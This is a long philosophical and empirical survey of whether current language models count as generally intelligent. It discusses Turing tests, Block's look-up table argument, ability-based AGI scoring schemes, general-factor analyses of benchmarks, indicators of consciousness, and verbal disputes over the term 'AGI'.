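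The passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe humans as "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and say that a pocket calculator lacks it, although it is superhuman at sums. According to these passages, any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but we can recognise paradigm cases without one. A further passage, in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, describes using hypothetical cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to work out the shape of the concept.

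They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then use the examples to remove requirements that people might read into it. General intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. It also doesn't require a mind built like ours.

Erika Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and his co-authors consider:

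- *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level*: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading large language models (LLMs) have reached the first two tiers. The group does not require the third tier, because few humans reach it. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

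They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is true, but a short conversation reveals less about a machine than about a person, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The expert tier partly makes up for this by covering several fields, not just conversation.

#### Bodies, goals and learning

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would regard an alien who spoke to us only by radio as intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he had to communicate almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They think critics demand a body only of AI systems, and they call this an anthropocentric bias.

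In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story found this puzzling because their definition of general intelligence is anthropocentric. It refers to the cognitive tasks that humans can do, which Story thinks include controlling a body. The radio alien might then be intelligent without having *general* intelligence in their sense. They could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, but the example of humans doesn't settle that, so they would have to decide it in their definition.

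Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body, and that the real issue is whether a system can learn from how its surroundings respond to it. Hawking had grown up healthy, so his case shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing most of their ability to move, but not that a system could acquire intelligence without ever having acted in the world.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about goals. They accept that current language models do not form independent goals, and that even programs that write software on their own typically start only when a user asks. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when consulted. They consider such an oracle intelligent, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy.

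Conner suggests instead that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Anyone who believes this will not accept the oracle as a paradigm case of general intelligence, so the example does not meet Schwitzgebel's requirement that examples be undisputed. The example clarifies what the four researchers mean by intelligence, but it gives Conner no reason to agree with them.

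They also discuss the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. He would rate the faster learner as more intelligent, so the example only restates the disagreement.

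#### What the examples leave open

The pocket calculator is also a weak contrast case because it differs from people in many ways. It does only one kind of task, cannot learn, has no goals and is not alive, and any of these differences could explain why it lacks general intelligence. The comment treats its narrow range of abilities as the relevant difference. If that is correct, a system with a wide enough range has what the calculator lacks. But a critic who thinks life or learning matters can accept both examples and still reject the conclusion.

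Kenny Easwaran, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, questioned the comment's assumption that humans are a paradigm case of general intelligence. The comment sets aside the view that nothing has general intelligence. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared the assumption. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can, but he may not have thought that intelligence could be universal in a similar way. If human abilities are just a large collection of special ones, "general intelligence" fails the condition that the category be real. For most purposes, though, it would be enough to ask whether a machine has a collection as large as ours.

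*Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post about the comment, notes a shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The second is a technical term, with definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter. Humans can't be paradigm cases of AGI because they aren't artificial, and no machine is an undisputed example. Showing that a system resembles people closely enough to be generally intelligent therefore doesn't show that it meets a particular company's definition of AGI.

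### Extrapolating from behaviour

Suppose everyone accepts that people are intelligent and calculators are not. To classify a machine that talks like a person, we still have to decide whether intelligence depends on what a system does or how it does it.

Turing's 1950 paper is the usual starting point for the view that behaviour is enough for intelligence. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

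Turing was not trying to define intelligence. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes him calling the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also thought it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the words. Rapaport understands the imitation game as a description of how we come to treat something as intelligent, but many later writers have used it as a test, under which anything that converses like a person counts as intelligent.

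Turing's criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman. As *Who are you? (2026)* points out, the pass mark people often quote, that the machine should fool the average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time in five minutes, was his prediction about machines around the year 2000.

#### Tests on language models

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge hold a five-minute text conversation with either a person or a program. Judges decided they were talking to a human in 54 per cent of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, 67 per cent of those with people, and 22 per cent of those with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

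PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a more demanding test that the same researchers reported in 2025. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the human. Judges guessing at random would pick the program half the time. The judges in the study picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona.

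Turing's own comparison would also need a round with a man and a woman. But if the man could at best reduce the judges to guessing, they would be wrong half the time, and GPT-4.5 fooled its judges much more often than that.

Turing test results depend a good deal on the set-up. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a language model. When their partner was a model, players identified it correctly 60 per cent of the time. Rapaport borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user chatting with a model may never notice anything odd, while an expert trying to expose it may succeed quickly. Rapaport therefore denies that there is one test that counts as "the" Turing test. He would rather know whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges.

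Several papers from 2026 change the task:

| Paper | What is different |
|---|---|
| *Beyond pass or fail (2026)* | GPT-4 and GPT-5 act as judges alongside people |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel! (2026)* | Several people and several AI systems take part |
| *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents (2026)* | The test extends to agents that act as well as talk |
| *RogueAI (2026)* | The judge questions two language models and tries to find out which one has instructions to deceive |

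The last of these starts from the observation that language models now routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence. According to *RogueAI*, this is because fluent text without a mind behind it used to be rare and is now everywhere.

Jones and Bergen found another reason for caution in how the judges decided. Style and social or emotional cues seemed to matter more than signs of intelligence in the traditional sense. A model that makes typing mistakes and sounds bored may do better than one that solves every puzzle. Someone who judges intelligence by behaviour can accept all this and still call current models intelligent, but should rely more on the models' performance at difficult tasks than on the 73 per cent.

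### Extrapolating from the process

Block thought that no test of behaviour could be enough to show intelligence. He knew that judges were easy to fool. The program ELIZA answered key words such as "father" with stock phrases, yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A better judge could correct this weakness, so Block wanted an objection that would hold even with a perfect judge. He therefore granted that we could say exactly which replies are sensible, and considered the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

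Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies. Suppose a test lasts an hour. Two people can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what his Aunt Bertha would say.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It continues this way until the hour is over.

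Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything because its programmers wrote all the replies in advance. It is intelligent by the behavioural definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, the definition is too broad, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

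Someone might object that, by this reasoning, no machine could have intelligence of its own, because people make every machine. Block answers that the programmers thought of each of the look-up machine's jokes themselves. If they had built a machine that could learn and solve problems, they would not have thought of its jokes, just as parents don't think of their children's.

Another objection is that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by behaviour. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. We stop thinking of Jones as a genius when we learn how he does it. So even on our ordinary concept of intelligence, behaviour can mislead us.

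Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from a human. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He says that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that some processes, such as looking everything up, do not count as intelligent. He says that the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, but admits that he cannot say exactly what this is.

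#### An impossible table

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so Block calculates that there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles that physicists estimate are in the observable universe.

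A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If he types fifty of the hundred sentences, the table needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even if each particle in the universe could store a whole conversation, the particles would run out at his sixth sentence, when the number of branches reaches 10⁹⁰.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation is a claim about the concept, and a single imaginary case can refute such a claim. He also suggests shrinking the table, for example by limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or adding tricks like ELIZA's. These would help only up to a point, because each additional exchange still multiplies the size of the table.

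His reply works against a definition, but it is less effective against someone who uses behaviour as evidence. Chen and colleagues do this when they say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates. A look-up table that could keep up a conversation for an hour would be impossibly large, so a system that does keep one up must be working out its replies in some other way. That is a reason to take a long, sensible conversation seriously.

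One might instead amend the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly *without* needing a table that grows so quickly. Block points out that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about the process. He also doubts that the amendment would exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in your body and uses the result to type what you would have typed. When you would be doing philosophy, he says, the computer is only calculating the paths of particles. This is a much weaker counterexample than the table, because the computer is close to the exact digital copy of a person's mind, which many people would accept as a general intelligence.

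### What this means for language models

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the look-up table against the *Nature* comment. He argues that we first understand intelligence from our own case and attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar. We infer this from their behaviour, but we should also consider everything else we know. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop, unless we know that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit and might have supplied the shop. Similarly, he says, we know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so that text is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person.

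This is a good answer to the charge of bias, because treating two systems differently is reasonable if we know different things about them. Maudlin would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

But Maudlin also needs to show that a language model works in the wrong way, and the look-up table example doesn't show this. When another contributor asked whether he would ever call a system intelligent just because it performed well, he said no and cited the look-up table. He added that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to establish. The reason for calling the table unintelligent doesn't directly apply to language models, because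 their developers did not write the answers in advance.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, gives a different reason. We explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we have no full explanation of how they think. He argues that we already have a sufficient explanation for language models, because we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. To establish that a system had general intelligence, we would need evidence that this mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

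Vannacci's standard is too strict. Every machine has some mechanism that fully accounts for what it does, so no machine could qualify as intelligent if its developers understood it well enough. The standard would also imply that a mathematician lacked intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained every step by which she finds a proof, even though they would only have explained how her intelligence works.

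We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it does so. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion cited studies of the circuits inside language models that suggest the models can pick up new patterns during a conversation. Another thought that the models only fill gaps between examples they have seen and fail when a task goes beyond those examples. Anyone who accepts Block's argument has to settle questions like this before deciding whether a model is intelligent.

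The table sets out what follows from the same paradigm and contrast cases under three ways of extending them.

| | Behaviour is enough | Any process except mere look-up | A process similar to ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Pocket calculator | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Look-up table for conversation | Intelligent | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |
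| Martian with a very different mind | Intelligent | Intelligent, if its processing is rich enough | Depends on how different it is |
| Language model that performs at expert level in many fields | Intelligent | Depends on what happens inside it | Not on present evidence, according to Maudlin |

The columns match for the first two rows, the only examples in the table that nearly everyone had already accepted, but they differ for the language model, which is the case people want to classify.

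### Would more examples help?

When two concepts fit the same examples, we can tell them apart by adding an example that fits only one. If a child thinks only blue figures are rectangles, her father can draw a red rectangle. To find out whether intelligence depends on behaviour or process, we would need an undisputed case that has one but not the other.

Most of the examples that come to mind don't help us tell whether intelligence depends on behaviour or on having an evolved nervous system. Einstein, a crow and an octopus all behave intelligently to some degree, and all are living creatures with evolved nervous systems. A thermostat and a toaster have neither the behaviour nor the nervous system. Adding a thousand more animals and appliances wouldn't help, because the two features would still occur together.

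The look-up table does separate them, and many people find it obviously unintelligent. If we accept it as a contrast case, we can rule out the view that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence. But the table is imaginary, and it excludes only one very peculiar process, so it does not help us choose between Block's modest condition and Maudlin's demand for a process like ours.

An undeniably intelligent machine would count against the idea that only living things can be intelligent, but not against any of these other views. But the parties dispute whether any machine is intelligent. If one of them lists a language model as either a paradigm case or a contrast case, the other will object that the list assumes the answer.

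We could look for the most natural way to continue the series, as Schwitzgebel does. He can ignore the feature of being conscious within thirty miles of the Earth's surface, because nobody would seriously think of it. But "being alive" is a natural category that biologists use every day, and many people find it plausible that only living things are intelligent. Others find it equally natural to group things by what they can do. So the condition that one category be obvious to the whole audience fails here, although it may hold among people who already think alike.

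Schwitzgebel prefers the less committed concept, which would leave open whether intelligence requires life or a particular process. Researchers could then study how people and machines solve problems and decide later which similarities are important. If they found that language models and human brains handle new problems by the same general methods, Maudlin would have reason to change his mind. If the methods had little in common, researchers would still have to decide whether "intelligence" refers to something with one underlying nature, as "water" does, or to more than one kind of thing, as "jade" does.

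A contributor to Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock, and people on Earth arguing about whether that is a game. The pastime is play but involves no choices or strategy. People learned the word "game" from examples that never forced them to choose between these features, so the contributor thinks we need new categories. That is reasonable advice for scientists, who can describe what a language model does without calling it intelligent or unintelligent.

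The examples could also change without anyone discovering anything. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport thinks ordinary usage has since changed, while educated opinion has not fully caught up. If everyone came to treat language models as standard examples of intelligence, the examples would no longer all be alive. Maudlin could still say that people had stopped using "intelligence" to mean what he meant by it.

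## Scoring systems against lists of abilities

People who disagree about whether a language model resembles a human in the right way may still agree about how well it reads, calculates or remembers. Some researchers therefore list the abilities that make up human intelligence and score AI systems on each one. The method resembles a cluster account of intelligence, but with scores in place of "yes" and "no". To get from the list to a verdict, someone has to choose:

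1. which abilities to include
2. which tests to use for each ability
3. how much weight each ability carries
4. how to combine the scores
5. what combined score is enough

Two people can agree on every test result and still reach different verdicts because they made one of these choices differently.

### Ten abilities and two models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

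The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had earlier listed sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and define ten abilities from the rest. They want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs, although they keep vision and hearing. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

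| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
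| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one learns from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage. A typical question is what was on the user's grocery list earlier in the week, and a model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones cannot answer it. In retrieval, both models earn points for fluency but none for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) add that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often than GPT-5, so another company's model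 would have had a different profile even in 2025.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent is therefore a score for one model from mid-2025, and it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers six models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it uses different tests and a logarithmic scale, so its scores are not percentages of what an educated adult can do. All six models had similarly uneven profiles, with their best scores in factual memory, language and social cognition, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning and the next-best model 2.37.

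Because a system needs 100 per cent to be AGI, every task on the list is necessary and the tasks together are sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues have therefore given an exact definition, but it has counterexamples. One of their sample questions is about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, which many well-educated adults could not describe. Another task is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which no human can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college education. The scoring is much stricter than the one-sentence definition it is meant to make precise.

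### What the weights do

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable options. But the effect of equal weights depends on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's list of sixteen treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the list of ten treats them as two, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the total. If we merge them and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 61 per cent. Newer versions of the theory also separate storage from retrieval, so the split is defensible, but psychologists did not make it to decide how much memory should count towards AGI.

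Someone who cared most about schooling might give half the total weight to knowledge, literacy and mathematics. GPT-5 would then score 68 per cent with the same test results.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but proposes a very different measure. It divides half the weight among four cognitive domains and gives the other half to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that having a body is central to human cognition. A program with no sensorimotor ability can therefore get at most half marks, however well it reasons. The theory describes human abilities but doesn't determine which of them a machine needs.

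### How the scores combine

Suppose an uneven system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, while an even system scores 75 per cent on all ten. Which system is closer to general intelligence depends on the rule for combining scores.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81 | 75 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 75 | Even |
| Minimum | 0 | 75 | Even |
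| Number of abilities at 70 or above | 9 | 10 | Even |
| Number of abilities at 80 or above | 9 | 0 | Uneven |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the result to zero. A system must therefore have at least some of every ability. With a cut-off of 70, a system judged by its minimum score must reach 70 on every ability, while under the arithmetic mean no single ability is necessary, because high scores on the others can make up for a zero.

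A high enough cut-off makes every ability necessary even with the mean. A system that scores zero on one of the ten abilities can average at most 90 per cent, so it fails any higher cut-off. Khoja and Hiscott discuss when a company might release a model that scores above 95 per cent, which requires more than 50 per cent on each ability. Khoja puts the chance of such a release at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. With a cut-off of 100 per cent, the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all give the same result. The choice between them therefore matters mostly for measuring progress, and for anyone who would declare AGI at a lower score.

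Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory storage and suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total instead. It uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

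Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p becomes very negative. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (a point higher than in Hendrycks and colleagues' table) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

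These figures depend partly on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16 per cent because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. A thousandth would give about 31 per cent, and a trillionth about 4. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on two different scales have no particular reason to match.

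Strict rules also produce strange results for people. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore close to zero overall if the lowest score set the total. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he scored above average on an intelligence test. Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, and an employer could reasonably require lasting memory. That is a reason to treat memory as necessary for independent work, but it doesn't show that memory storage is necessary for general intelligence.

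### Depth and breadth

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid a single total. As Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains, they grade systems on six levels and separately classify them as narrow or general. The levels measure depth, mostly by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill:

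- *No AI*
- *Emerging*: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- *Expert*: at least as good as the top 10 per cent
- *Virtuoso*: at least as good as the top 1 per cent
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone

The division between narrow and general is based on the range of tasks a system can do. A chess engine can be superhuman and still be narrow. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The bundle of job programs from the OpenAI example would not qualify because it could not learn new skills.

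Later writers disagree about where *Levels of AGI* puts language models. Aguilera Briones (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026) says they are Emerging AGI, and that no public system has reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people mean by AGI. Krakauer (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026) says they are Competent but narrow. Both are partly right, because Morris and colleagues list language models as Emerging for general use and as Competent for a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

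A Competent AGI must reach the median on *most* cognitive tasks. This rule counts tasks and does not average them, so excellent chess cannot make up for failure at ten other tasks. But someone still has to list the tasks, decide how many count as "most", and measure how well skilled adults do them. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition", but the definition fits that description only after this work is done. A later Google framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), addresses this gap with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match and a method for evaluating systems on them.

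With a shorter list and a lower cut-off, AGI has already arrived. The consultancy Forrester defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the first of four stages, though it only just passed on two of the three criteria. Its learning, for example, lasted for a single session. But the first stage requires only effective action "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system could reach it without meeting Forrester's own definition of AGI, which requires autonomy and work across domains.

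A low score or level doesn't show that a system is safe, which is one reason developers have separate levels for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise define "Pandemic AI" as AI that could engineer new pathogens, and say it might arrive before AGI.

### A general factor in AI models

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean the general factor that links people's scores on different mental tests. Krakauer looked for a similar factor among AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing.

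The eight benchmarks with enough overlapping scores were all positively correlated with one another, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.82. Krakauer then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variation in the scores. If it captured all the variation, a model's total would be enough to work out its score on every benchmark. In humans, this total typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), it captured 90 per cent.

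Some of this is because later models are better at nearly everything. A sample that mixes old and new models will therefore show high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent, still well above the usual human range.

The "rise and fall" in the title refers to a comparison between periods. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to specialise, after all of them had at first followed the same approach of larger models and more data. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only seven models. The share fell further, to 64 per cent, on four benchmarks, but that figure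 comes from four models, too few for a statistical test. Krakauer also saw signs of a second factor that separates reasoning from recall, but no test confirmed it.

Krakauer's conclusion that models gain some abilities at the expense of others does not follow from the evidence given. After subtracting the general factor from the scores, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. All five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If five numbers always add up to zero and vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

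### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A general factor describes differences between models, so a strong one doesn't mean that any model is generally intelligent. An ability that every model lacks produces no differences. If every model scored zero on memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, adding that test to Krakauer's data would leave the general factor as strong as before.

The general factor may not have the same cause in models as in people. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and aim for high scores on benchmarks they know. Any of these practices could make scores rise together even if no shared ability caused it. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models, preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence.

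The same problem affects individual tests. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, asks people to find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most humans when given the problems as images. When given the same problems as text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most humans. People with normal sight see the shapes easily, so the test measures their reasoning, but it may mainly measure a model's vision. A list of abilities derived from human scores classifies it as a reasoning test in both cases.

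Memory is harder to score because it requires deciding what counts as part of the system. A model can make up for missing long-term storage by rereading a long record of earlier events, and for unreliable recall by searching outside sources. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

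A model's score can depend heavily on the software used with it. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the test organisers' software, and 99.9 per cent with software from OpenAI that improved its memory. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what the model itself can learn, while the higher one is more useful to someone who plans to use the model with OpenAI's software.

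Hendrycks and colleagues' list is more useful as a checklist than as a theory of how machine minds work. It can draw attention to a missing ability that mathematics benchmarks, however many, would never reveal. But its ten divisions are based on abilities that vary somewhat independently in people, and the important divisions in a machine may be different, for example between solving a problem in words and solving the same problem in pictures.

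### Indicators of consciousness

A list can also be useful without a total or a cut-off. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists fourteen indicators of consciousness drawn from several scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace with limited capacity, from which the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Two of the indicators are therefore such a workspace and the broadcasting of its contents. The indicators mainly concern how a system works, because a language model can learn from human writing to talk as if it were conscious.

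Butlin, Long and colleagues claim that systems with more of the indicators are better candidates for consciousness. They do not claim that the indicators define consciousness, or that a system with a certain number of them must be conscious. Each indicator should raise or lower how probable someone thinks it is that a system is conscious. In 2023 they found no strong candidate among existing systems, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that met the indicators. They developed the method further in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

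Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is conscious, and that 60 per cent of conscious systems would have a global workspace but only 20 per cent of other systems would. If she learns that the system has a workspace, her credence that it is conscious should rise to 25 per cent. If she learns that it doesn't, her credence should fall to about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Butlin, Long and colleagues give no such formula, but the example shows how an indicator can be evidence without being necessary or sufficient. She can't repeat the calculation for every indicator as if they were independent, because several come from the same theory and may all fail as evidence if that theory is wrong.

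The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis. The main criticism is that functionalism may be false. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a computer could meet all fourteen indicators and not be conscious. Someone who thinks functionalism has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that no computer could be conscious if it is false, should never put the chance that a computer is conscious above 50 per cent, however many indicators it meets.

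## Disputes about the word and disputes about the systems

People who agree about every score a system has earned can still disagree about whether it is AGI. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC puzzles, reported record scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

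Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

### Chalmers' test

The psychologist William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James answered that it depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so there is nothing left to find out.

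In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Ask the parties to restate their disagreement, or part of it, without that word.
3. If they still disagree, and not just because of some other word, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they find nothing to disagree about, it was probably only verbal.

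If one person uses "AGI" for systems that do most paid work and another uses it for systems that learn as people do, they can also replace the word with two terms, "work-AGI" and "learning-AGI", and ask about each separately.

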